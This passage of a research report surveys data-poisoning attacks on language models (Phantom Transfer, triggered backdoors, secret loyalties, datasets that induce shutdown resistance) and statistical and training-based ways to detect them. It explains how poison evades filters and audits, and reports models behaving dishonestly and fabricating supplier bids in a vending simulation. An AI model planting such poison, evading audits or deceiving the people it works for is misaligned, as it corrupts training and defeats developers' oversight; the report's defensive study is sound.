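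The other defences did no better overall. GPT-4.1 mini still named the target on 30% to 82% of questions after the four methods that look for clusters and outliers were applied. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. Even when trained on real poisoned examples, the classifier was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among its five categories.

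The outlier methods need a clean majority against which poisoned examples stand out, and these datasets were wholly poisoned, so their failure is not very surprising. We can infer little from it about how the same methods would do on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

### Where the same filters worked

The researchers also ran the word-frequency checks and model judges on earlier attacks, to show that the defences were not simply bad.

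| Dataset | Version of the checks | Recall, word frequency | Recall, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A backdoor with an odd inserted word | Basic | 100% | 100% |
| Facts implying the Hitler persona | Oracle | 100% | 100% |
| Israeli dishes, also from Betley and colleagues | Oracle | 0% | 100% |
| Two reconstructed attacks that hide information in ordinary answers | Oracle | Not tested | 100% |

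False-positive rates were below 0.1%, except for the basic judge's rate of 6.0% on the first dataset. The judge for the last row was GPT-5, a larger model than the one used elsewhere, and the researchers gave it the code that the attack used.

The second and third rows are encouraging for an auditor, because a judge given the target recognised every one of those harmless-looking facts. In practice the auditor would first have to guess the target, but after a correct guess an ordinary filter might be able to find the poisoned examples. Phantom Transfer is harder to stop because the filter failed even when the researchers gave it the target.

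A stronger judge finds more. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence". About one in 200 of the published Catholicism examples contained a listed word. When they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a sample of the examples with the original judging instructions, it rejected about half of those that contained a listed word and 2% of the others. They then generated new data with the same teacher and used Gemini as the filter, and a student trained on it with rank-1 LoRA named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single training run, but it suggests that part of the bias is visible in the wording and that the original judge was too weak to detect it. Feng and colleagues also cite follow-up work in which people could often identify the preference by reading the data. *Phantom Transfer* contains no formal test with human readers.

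This may also explain how the trait spreads between unrelated models. Many models learn the same associations between words and subjects from similar pre-training text, so a slight preference for certain words could push all of them toward the same target. One example that the oracle judge removed from the United Kingdom data was a party checklist that included "bin liners", which became "trash bags" in the paraphrased version.

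One result does not fit this explanation neatly. The researchers also biased a teacher by altering its internal activations instead of instructing it, and they kept all the examples in which it openly praised the target. In most settings, students trained on these examples named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time. The researchers call this result confusing, and it means that openly biased text is not always the more dangerous kind.

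### How much of the dataset has to be poisoned

All of those results come from datasets in which every example was poisoned. When the researchers added clean data, the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. At a 40% share, a dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This differs from the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, which needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples regardless of the dataset's size.

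The type of prompt also made a large difference. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts. Open-ended prompts presumably give the teacher more choice of words. An auditor with limited time should therefore check stories and advice before arithmetic.

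*Phantom Transfer* does not show that an attacker could do this with less than 1% of the data. One dishonest annotator in the invented mixture would control 0.4%, far below the rates in these experiments. A compromised contractor, with 40% of the mixture, or the publisher of a large merged dataset would be a more plausible attacker. A developer who has one outside model write all the labels is most exposed, because that model's operator could influence every example.

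### Questioning the trained models

The researchers audited Gemma-3 models after training, comparing those that had learned to favour Reagan with an unpoisoned one. In the simplest audit, they asked questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off in the answers. It flagged the poisoned models in 100% of evaluations and the clean model in 30%, a clear difference, though a single flag would not prove poisoning. The questions closely resembled those used to measure the attack, so this audit might work less well against an attacker with another kind of goal.

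Other audits did less well. Petri, a tool in which one model tests another in conversation and a third grades the exchange, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Pre-filling, in which the auditor writes the first words of an answer about loyalty and the model continues it, gave mixed results.

The researchers also built a version with a trigger, using 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. In the poisoned half, they paired prompts worded with slight sympathy for a certain politician with answers from a teacher model biased in favor of Catholicism. They filtered out references to both. After training, all four student models mentioned Catholicism more often when a question named the politician than when it did not. Searching the examples for the politician's name would not have revealed the trigger, because the filters had removed it. The attack seems to depend on the pairing,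 because it worked much worse with Catholicism as the trigger and the politician as the target.

Direct questioning and pre-filling worked much less well against this version, because an auditor who never mentions the politician sees mostly normal answers. The poison rate was 50%, again far more than one annotator could supply.

### Thousands of datasets with surprising side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with side effects that nobody would expect from reading them. Ye and colleagues, at the AI research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search and published 6,575 such datasets. Each contains about 150 examples and makes a model fine-tuned on it show one of eight behaviours more often. These behaviours include threatening users, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if from the nineteenth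 century.

To measure a side effect, they fine-tuned a model M on a dataset D and gave the result, M_D, a fixed set of test prompts for the behaviour B. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour, and they averaged the scores:

$$E_B(M_D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_B,\; y \sim M_D(x)}\left[J_B(x, y)\right]$$

Here P_B is the set of test prompts, and J_B(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x. A dataset qualified only if its average score was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model.

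Researchers produced 9,119 candidate datasets by several methods, including a version of Phantom Transfer and an evolutionary search that repeatedly revised dataset descriptions. A stronger judge not used in the search confirmed the effect in 72%. A model judge rated many of the confirmed datasets as natural as real post-training data. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

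The search used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models with up to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five. The share fell to 53% for the least predictable datasets, those whose side effect none of three model auditors could identify.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the effects. They collected 168 predictions from 21 machine-learning researchers, after excluding four participants who failed an attention check. For each dataset, participants could read up to 150 examples and chose one of the eight behaviours. Many datasets turned out to cause several of the behaviours, so the main score counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of them.

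| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | Frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% is less impressive than it sounds. When the model, a version of GPT-5.6, did not choose the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study happened to cause. Giving that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers scored. The stricter score is better evidence that the model could infer something from the data, because that approach would score only 12.5%.

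### What a model can offer by reading the whole dataset

An auditor can show a model a batch of examples together and ask what training on them might do. In the study just described, the model chose from a list of eight behaviours, which a real auditor would not have. Ye and colleagues came closer to the real task by having Claude Opus 4.8 name four possible side effects of each dataset. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the behaviour the dataset was built to cause, though some of those guesses may have described a different effect that the dataset did have.

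These results support testing for the side effects a model predicts, but they don't support clearing a dataset because the model found nothing. The model missed some effects, and its false-positive rate can't be measured here because every dataset in the collection had a side effect. A model told to name four side effects will presumably name four for harmless data too. Using a larger model may not help, since larger models were not always better at predicting the effects.

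How the auditor chooses the batch probably matters as much as the choice of model. If one annotator wrote 400 poisoned examples out of 100,000, a random batch of 150 would contain, on average, fewer than one of them. A batch of 150 from that annotator alone would show the pattern most clearly. The auditor can use the contractor's annotator identifiers to build such batches, and can compare the model's answers for different annotators who worked on the same task.

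It is unknown whether small datasets of this kind would still have their effects when mixed with a lot of other training data. Ye and colleagues trained on each dataset separately, and even then the effects were often modest. They also tested only single exchanges, so the results may not apply to agents or long conversations.

### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a side effect of this kind that reached a released model. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

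The account is a few sentences long and does not identify who made the material, where it came from or whether contractors worked on it. Ye and colleagues call it a "business skill dataset", but Anthropic calls it only "training", in a discussion of its training environments, so it may not have consisted of SFT examples. Nothing suggests an attack. Anthropic does not explain how it traced the dishonesty to this training.

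The business training may not have been the only cause either. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine company, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had also used deceptive business practices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later made up bids from suppliers in the same simulation.

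Removing the training hurt performance. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misbehaviour in the simulation, but it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. Starting with $500, it ended the simulated year with $2,992 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The lost training probably explains only part of that gap. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned so long at this setting that it kept running out of room to remember earlier events. One setting lower, Opus 4.8 ended with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971.

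*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a LessWrong commentary, suggests another possible drawback. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and practice against adversarial agents might have helped it resist such attacks. Anthropic has not confirmed the connection. But if the same training produced both the useful skills and the dishonesty, deleting a few bad examples would not have separated them.

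## Checking samples and patterns in a delivered dataset

An auditor who cannot read all 100,000 examples in the invented mixture can read a random sample. The reassurance from a clean sample depends on how many examples the auditor reads, how many in the mixture are poisoned, and how often the auditor recognises a poisoned example when reading it.

### How many examples to read

Suppose that k of N examples are poisoned and the auditor reads n examples chosen at random. Each poisoned example has a probability of n/N of landing in the sample, so it stays out with probability 1 − n/N. The sample contains no poison only if all k stay out, which gives

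$$P(\text{at least one}) \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{k}$$

The formula treats the k examples as independent, which isn't quite true, because each one that stays out makes the next slightly more likely to be in. The exact probability is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

but the difference is negligible for a dataset this large.

If 50 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 5,800, which takes about 97 hours at one minute each.

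Reading a poisoned example only helps if the reader recognises it. If readers recognise a share s of the poison they see, n/N in the formula becomes s × n/N. If s is one in five, a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example requires reading about 29,000 examples, which takes about 480 hours.

| Poisoned examples in 100,000 | Reading needed for 95%, if readers recognise all poison | If they recognise one in five |
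| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25,900 | Impossible (89% after reading everything) |
| 20 | 13,900 | 69,600 |
| 50 | 5,800 | 29,100 |
| 400 | 750 | 3,700 |

The first two rows matter most because the earlier evidence best supports a threshold of 10 to 20 poisoned examples. Random sampling is a weak defence against an attack that small, but it has a good chance of exposing an annotator who poisoned all 400 of their examples.

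Vets face the same problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the usual solution in a review of statistical methods for this problem. The vets choose a "design prevalence", a low level of infection that they want to rule out, and calculate how likely their tests would be to miss it. They also follow up every positive result until they have confirmed or cleared it. An auditor could use 50 in 100,000 as the design prevalence. A clean sample of 5,800 would then be good evidence that fewer than 50 examples are poisoned, but not that none are.

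How likely poisoning still is after a clean sample depends on how likely the auditor thought it was beforehand. Suppose they thought there was a 10% chance that the delivery contained 50 poisoned examples, and otherwise none. A clean sample of 1,000 reduces that chance only to 6.3%, even if the readers recognise every poisoned example they see. A clean sample of 5,800 reduces it to 0.6% with the same readers, but only to 5.8% with readers who recognise one poisoned example in five.

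### Whose examples to read

Reading the same number of examples from every annotator is barely more effective than sampling at random. Suppose one of the contractor's 100 annotators wrote all 50 poisoned examples. Reading 25 examples from each annotator, 2,500 in all, has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. Reading 2,500 drawn at random from the contractor's 40,000 has a 96% chance, because a random sample that large includes about 25 from each person.

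Reading a lot from a few randomly chosen annotators is much worse. An auditor who picks 25 annotators and reads 100 examples from each also reads 2,500, but has a 75% chance of skipping the dishonest one altogether. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* measures this loss by the design effect, D:

$$D = 1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

Here b is the number of examples read per annotator, and ρ measures how much more alike one annotator's examples are than examples from different annotators. In this case ρ is about 0.12 and D about 13, so the 2,500 examples give as much information as roughly 190 drawn at random.

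If the delivery includes contributor identifiers, the auditor gains more by concentrating on annotators who are new or unusual. They might have joined just before the project, submitted work much faster than their colleagues, or kept returning to one subject. Suppose ten of the 100 annotators stand out like this, and readers recognise one in five of the poisoned examples they read. The table compares three ways of allocating the same 2,500 readings.

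| Read from each of the ten | Read from each of the other 90 | Chance of finding poison if one of the ten wrote it | If one of the other 90 did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 25 | 47% | 47% |
| 70 | 20 | 83% | 39% |
| 160 | 10 | 98% | 22% |

The weighting in the last row beats equal sampling only if there is at least a one in three chance that the poisoner is among the ten suspected annotators. The milder weighting in the middle row needs a chance of only about one in six. Ten annotators picked at random would include the poisoner one time in ten, so even weak evidence can justify mild weighting. But an attacker who buys an old account with a normal work history will not stand out as new.

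Once a reader confirms one poisoned example, the auditor should have everything by the same author read. Reading 400 examples takes less than seven hours, and readers who now know what to look for should recognise more than one in five of the poisoned ones. The 60,000 public examples may have no named authors, but the auditor can have everything from the same source dataset or upload read instead.

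### Why most flags are wrong

An automatic check can cover every example, but when poison is rare, most of what it flags will be clean. Take a check with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. With 50 poisoned examples in the mixture, it flags 45 of them along with about 5,000 of the 99,950 clean ones. For a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r k}{r k + f(N - k)}$$

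which here is 0.9%. The developer could simply delete everything flagged, leaving five poisoned examples and losing 5% of the clean data. But then nobody would learn that there had been an attack, or who was behind it.

A second, slower check can make these flags usable, because it has to cover only about 5,000 examples. A person could read them in 84 hours, compared with 1,670 for the full dataset. If the second check also has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples it receives, about 40 poisoned and 50 clean examples remain flagged, so nearly half of the final flags are correct. The combined recall falls to 81% because each check misses some poisoned examples. About ten poisoned examples stay in the data unless the auditor finds them by tracing the other 40 to their author.

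This works only if the second check relies on different evidence. Two models that both flag awkward wording will share many false alarms and miss much of the same poison. The first check also needs decent recall, because the second runs only on the examples the first one flags. The model judge that Furukawa and Oprea tested caught only 4% of the poison and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean examples. At those rates, it would send the second check about two poisoned examples from the mixture and about 4,700 clean ones.

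### Labels, endings and duplicates

Some attacks leave patterns that nobody would notice in a single example but that a program can find by comparing examples. Auditors can run these structural checks without knowing the attacker's aim. Most of the computation is light for 100,000 examples, so the main effort is people reviewing the results.

The simplest check is to look for many dissimilar prompts that share one short label. A program converts labels to lower case, strips punctuation and counts identical ones. It then measures how similar the prompts behind each repeated label are, using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Labels with the least similar prompts are listed first. A film review task may contain thousands of "positive" labels, but its prompts are all reviews. Fifty unrelated requests answered only with "Sure", as in the attack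 that Tan and colleagues tested, would be near the top of the list.

An attacker could evade this check by wording the agreement in ten different ways, leaving only five examples in each group. Tan and colleagues used a single one-word label throughout, so it is unclear whether about 50 examples would still be enough to create the backdoor with varied wording. Also counting the first few words of every label would catch attacks in which longer answers all begin the same way.

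The next check is for repeated prompt endings. The program counts how often each ending of one to five words occurs, and a person sets aside those that come from a known template. The program then compares the labels of prompts with each remaining ending to the labels of similar prompts without it. It should do the same for openings.

An attacker can avoid this check by varying the trigger's position, but that may make the attack less effective. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) inserted a short phrase into 181 positive film reviews, 5% of the positive ones, without changing their labels. They then trained an 80-million-parameter model to classify reviews and counted how often the phrase made it classify a negative review as positive.

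| Position of the phrase, in training and testing | Success on the same review collection | Success on another collection of film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End | 99% | 73% |
| Start | 93% | 67% |
| After the tenth word | 85% | 41% |
| Random | 64% | 17% |

Placing the phrase at random weakened the backdoor considerably, especially on unfamiliar reviews. Placing it after the tenth word weakened the backdoor less, and a search of openings and endings would miss it there. Counting every short phrase in any position would catch it, but would also produce a far longer list of ordinary phrases to review.

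A search for near-duplicates finds poisoned examples that an attacker made by writing a few texts and reusing them with small changes. A program splits each text into overlapping runs of several words and measures what share of these runs two texts have in common. Checking every pair among 100,000 examples would take five billion comparisons, so the program computes a short fingerprint for each text and compares only those with similar fingerprints. Ordinary datasets also contain many duplicates, so the auditor should look first at groups that come from one contributor or have surprisingly different labels.

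Many developers delete duplicates automatically, which can destroy evidence, so it is better to record the size and author of each group of duplicates first. The search should also compare prompts with labels, because in Furukawa and Oprea's attack, the attacker submits the same question once as a prompt and once as a label. None of the four detection methods they tested checks for this. Rewording one copy would defeat a search for shared wording, though embeddings might still place the two copies close together.

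### Counting words

A trigger that appears in many poisoned prompts should be unusually common beside the attacker's chosen label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) used this idea to remove poisoned examples from text-classification data, scoring words by how strongly they were tied to one label. Raghuram and colleagues used a similar score for a word w and a suspected target label y_t:

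$$\text{LLR}(w; y_t) = \log \frac{P(w \mid y = y_t)}{P(w \mid y \neq y_t)}$$

A word scores high for a label when it is common in examples with that label and rare in the others. In this method, a program removes very common words such as "and", scores the rest, and keeps perhaps the top 100. It then inserts each of these into examples with other labels and checks whether the fine-tuned model changes its answer. This second step requires a model trained on the suspect data, so it takes much more compute than counting words.

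With 5% of the positive reviews poisoned, the trigger word had the highest score, 2.71 compared with 2.34 for the next word. At 1% and 3%, its score was still more than two standard deviations above the average. That is a fairly weak result, because if the scores followed a normal distribution, more than 200 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 would score that high by chance. The second step separates the trigger from those words.

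Synonyms make triggers harder to find. When the researchers replaced one word of a trigger phrase with a close synonym at test time, the backdoor still worked on at least 95% of reviews from one collection. An attacker could therefore spread the poison over several wordings, so that each appears less often than a single trigger would. The researchers had to accept lower scores and test more candidate words to deal with synonyms and false labels.

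All of this comes from small models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Most SFT data has no such categories, so the auditor has to compare word frequencies with those in a trusted reference dataset or between contributors. Comparing contributors can be far more sensitive. Suppose a word appears in 5% of ordinary prompts and in all 50 poisoned ones. In the full mixture, the poison raises the count from about 5,000 to about 5,050, an increase smaller than the normal variation of about 70 either way. Among the dishonest annotator's 400 prompts, it raises the count from about 20 to more than 65, where the normal variation is only four or five.

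Comparing thousands of words for each of 100 annotators will still produce many false alarms. An annotator who writes only about tax will use "deduction" more than anyone else, so the auditor should compare people who did the same task. Word-frequency checks can also entirely miss poison that has no repeated word. They caught only about 5% of the Phantom Transfer examples, even when the researchers knew the target.

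### Reviewers when poison is rare

The sampling figures above depend heavily on how often reviewers recognise poison, and there is little direct evidence on this at realistic poisoning rates. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (Wencong You and Daniel Lowd, 2025), seven students read texts of which half were poisoned. They knew what they were looking for but still missed between 22% and 94% of the poison, depending on its type. The 94% was for plain paraphrases that hardly worked as an attack. Among types that succeeded more than 70% of the time, the students missed 22% to 76%.

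In a real delivery, poison would be much rarer, and research on airport screeners and radiologists suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. But these are searches for objects in images, and reading examples one at a time may work differently. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they counted more borderline items as belonging to it. Dataset reviewers rarely learn whether they were right either, so they might raise more false alarms instead of missing more poison.

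Model reviewers, like human ones, can read too few examples. Egler and colleagues also gave a model access to the training data behind their eight attacks. When it could only view examples, it identified 23.1% of the bad datasets at a 1% false-positive rate. It requested examples one at a time and usually stopped after about 20 steps. Even if it had spent all 20 steps reading, it would have had only an 18% chance of seeing a bad example in the dataset that had ten among 1,000. It found this attack after other models summarised all the data in chunks and gave it the summaries.

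Low poison rates also make a model's warnings less reliable. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, when 12.5% of the dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that a monitor rated most concerning were actually poisoned, compared with one of three when the rate was 3.125%.

### Planting test examples

An auditor can test reviewers by planting harmless examples in the data and counting how many the reviewers catch. One set might be 20 recipes that all recommend the same made-up brand of flour. Each reads like an ordinary recipe, much as clean-label poison would. The auditor scatters the planted examples at random, keeps a private list of them and their hashes, and removes every one before training.

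Airports do something similar. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and alerts screeners immediately when they spot one. Screeners who miss too many in a month need more training.

Planted examples can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a real target in only 10% of the trials. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets and gave feedback after each. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with similar-looking real targets. Planting recipes with a suspicious brand might therefore help reviewers spot promotion without helping them spot insecure code.

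Planting known bad examples among the ones being checked is also not necessarily better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

Measuring reviewers' recall with planted examples takes a lot of reading. If planted examples make up 0.5% of the data, a reviewer has to read about 4,000 examples to encounter 20. Catching 16 of the 20 suggests a recall of 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Planting a higher proportion gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of reading, but reviewers may then come to expect poison and catch more of it than they would in normal work.

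A good score is also weak evidence that reviewers would catch kinds of poison the auditor didn't think to plant. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted examples, and the auditor calculates from this that reading 7,300 examples gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 poisoned ones. If reviewers would recognise only 20% of the attacker's examples, the real chance is 52%.

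## Testing the data by training on it

A trial training run can reveal poison that reviewers would not recognise, because training responds to patterns across all the examples. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on the suspect data, then examines how well the copy learned each example, how it represents each one internally, or how its behaviour has changed. To identify the poisoned examples, the auditor still has to assume something about how they differ from clean ones, or already have some sign of the attack.

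### Removing examples that the model finds hard

Examples with false labels tend to have a high loss early in training, because the model learns from the rest of the data to give those labels a low probability. Wan and colleagues used this to filter their own poisoned data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over data that included 100 falsely labelled examples, computed its loss on every example, and removed those with the highest loss.

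Half of the poison was in the top 6.3% of the data, or roughly 315 examples. After retraining without those examples, the model misjudged 35.2% of the test texts containing the trigger, down from 92.8%. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3.0%. The method requires one short training run and one more pass to compute the losses. In the invented mixture, 6.3% would be 6,300 examples. Instead of deleting them, a person could read them in 105 hours.

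The result depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss.

| When they measured the loss | Data they had to remove to eliminate half the poison |
| --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two passes | 6.3% |
| After six passes | 53.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model does poorly on many clean examples as well as the poisoned ones. After six passes through the data, it has learned the poisoned examples too, and the filter does slightly worse than deleting examples at random. An auditor could choose when to filter by planting some falsely labeled examples and seeing when they rank highest, although the best time to catch those may not be the best time to catch the attacker's.

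In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) got a much worse result with a different kind of poison, which teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group of people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, then discarded the half of the dataset with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half the dataset at random would.

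Their explanation is that the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so it found the poisoned refusals easy. They support this with a calculation. Suppose the model refuses a question with probability p, and training raises that probability to α. The smallest change to its distribution of answers that achieves this, measured by KL divergence, is

$$D = \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

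Raising the rate of refusals from 5% to 90% gives a D of about 2.4, using natural logarithms. Raising the rate of another type of answer from 0.01% to 90% gives a D of about 8.0, and more if the wording within that type also has to change. In a small experiment with 100 prompts, training on refusals produced a lower loss and smaller weight changes than training on unfamiliar answers.

Timing could explain the failure equally well. Al Mamun and colleagues measured the loss after six passes over the data. Wan and colleagues' filter had also stopped working by that point, on poison it caught fairly well after two passes. Al Mamun and colleagues report no earlier measurement, so it is unclear whether poisoned refusals have a low loss throughout training or only by the sixth pass.

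Wan and colleagues tested their loss filter only against poison with false labels. Clean-label poison would probably be harder to catch this way, because the model is less likely to assign a low probability to a correct label.

### Outliers in the model's internal representations

Each layer of a model turns an example into activations, a long list of numbers that represents the text. If poisoned examples produce unusual activations, a program could find them even when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Two well-known methods, both developed for classifiers, are based on this idea.

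Activation clustering takes the examples that share a label, compresses their activations to a few dimensions, and divides them into two groups. The auditor then inspects the smaller group. The method assumes that the model predicts the label from the trigger in poisoned examples and from the ordinary content in clean ones. But the algorithm will divide any dataset in two, poisoned or not. With 50 poisoned examples among 100,000, the two groups would more likely be code and prose, or two languages, than poisoned and clean.

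The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the examples furthest along it. It assumes that the poison is responsible for that direction. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and their average activations lie a distance Δ from the clean average, the poison adds this much variance along the line between the two averages:

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

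To dominate, this must exceed σ², the variance of the strongest ordinary pattern in the data, so Δ must exceed roughly σ/√(ε(1−ε)). That threshold is about 45σ for 50 poisoned examples in 100,000, but about 3σ for the same 50 among one annotator's 400 examples. An auditor should therefore run either method on one contributor at a time. This grouping also partly makes up for the lack of categories in most SFT data.

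There is little direct evidence on how well these methods detect a small number of poisoned SFT examples. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, they failed on datasets that had no clean majority to compare with. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler outlier score in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly training on it would change the weights. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every poisoned example ranks above every clean one and about equal to the poison rate if the order is random. With 10% of the data poisoned, gradient size scored 0.115 and a random order scored 0.105.

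Al Mamun and colleagues tested a detector trained on activations from known attacks. They used it to check prompts given to a trained model, not the training examples themselves. They reported at least 98% accuracy on two ordinary backdoors but only 5% to 13% on the poisoned refusals. The detector was trained on refusals about men and tested on refusals about a political party, so it may have learned the topic more than the attack.

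### Tracing a behaviour to the examples that caused it

Suppose someone testing the trial model notices that it speaks badly of one politician. Data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible. The exact way to find out would be to retrain without each example in turn, which would take 100,000 runs for the invented mixture. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model:

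$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of the hostile answer, and L(z) is the loss on example z. The gradients ∇φ and ∇L(z) describe how each would change with the weights, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. A high score means giving z more weight in training should strengthen the behaviour. Some methods save compute by leaving out H and comparing the gradients directly. The auditor ranks the examples by score, reads those at the top, and retrains without them to check whether the behaviour goes away.

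Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested whether a bad output can be traced to the training examples behind it, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They put a trigger in 250 of 5,000 instruction examples and changed the tone of the answers in those examples. Six existing methods ranked the training examples by their influence on a triggered output, but they found the poisoned ones little better than chance. The best AUPRC was 0.113, compared with about 0.05 for a random order. One reason is that short responses have larger gradients, so an example's length can affect its rank more than its content does.

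The researchers' own method scored 1.000 on all three models. It represents each example by the model's activations at the end of the prompt and their gradient at the start of the response, then searches for training examples similar to the suspicious output. It took 0.37 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.11 hours for standard influence functions.

The perfect score probably overstates the benefit to an auditor. Every poisoned prompt began with the same trigger, and so did the prompts used to start the search. Anyone who already had one of those prompts could have found the poison by searching the data for that prompt's opening. An earlier study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that influence functions became much less accurate when the poison used several triggers, while comparing activations still worked fairly well.

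The 2026 study by the same group used a backdoor that a text search would not isolate, because its trigger worked only in certain contexts. Of 5,000 science questions, 500 had the trigger in an active context with a wrong answer, and another 500 had it in an inactive context with the right answer. The trained model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of triggered questions in an active context and answered the other questions with about 94% accuracy.

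One method, TracIn, compares gradients at several points during training. Its success depended on how the researchers measured the behaviour.

| What they measured in the suspicious output | AUPRC |
| --- | --- |
| The model's score for the wrong answer | 0.872 |
| That score's lead over the best alternative | 0.782 |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.481 |
| Loss on the explanation only | 0.104 |
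| Nothing (random order) | 0.105 |

The explanations were the same as in clean examples, and only the final letter was wrong. Averaging the loss over the whole response therefore mixed one informative token with many uninformative ones.

Retraining without the top 10% of examples in the best ranking cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples instead cut it to 5.0%. The first result is surprising because about 80 poisoned examples must have remained, more than enough to create a backdoor in other experiments. The 500 correct examples with the same trigger may have kept the remaining poisoned examples from having much effect.

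This success required both prompts that set off the backdoor and the attacker's answer. With other combinations of prompt and answer, which is what an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would be using, no measure scored above 0.309 and most were near chance.

A general change in a model's attitude is easier to notice but can be harder to trace to a few examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples and retraining lowered this only to about 40%. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about the original rate, so the remaining four-fifths could easily do the same.

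Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, had more success with mixtures of good and bad examples. They scored training examples against a direction in the model's activations instead of a single suspicious output, which makes the search less dependent on shared wording. The direction represents a concept that the auditor has to choose, such as "evil". Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the behaviour on all four datasets.

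Tests on ordinary training data have given conflicting results about whether filtering out examples reduces a behaviour. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports on many attribution methods, none of which beat random filtering for most behaviours. In one case, fewer than 0.2% of documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, however, traced a model's new tendency to help with some harmful requests to particular preference data, and filtering out those examples reduced the tendency.

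Models can apparently learn much of an assistant's usual manner from almost any part of the data, so removing a few examples changes little. A backdoor should be easier to remove once someone has traced it, because the clean data doesn't teach it.

### Training without one supplier's data

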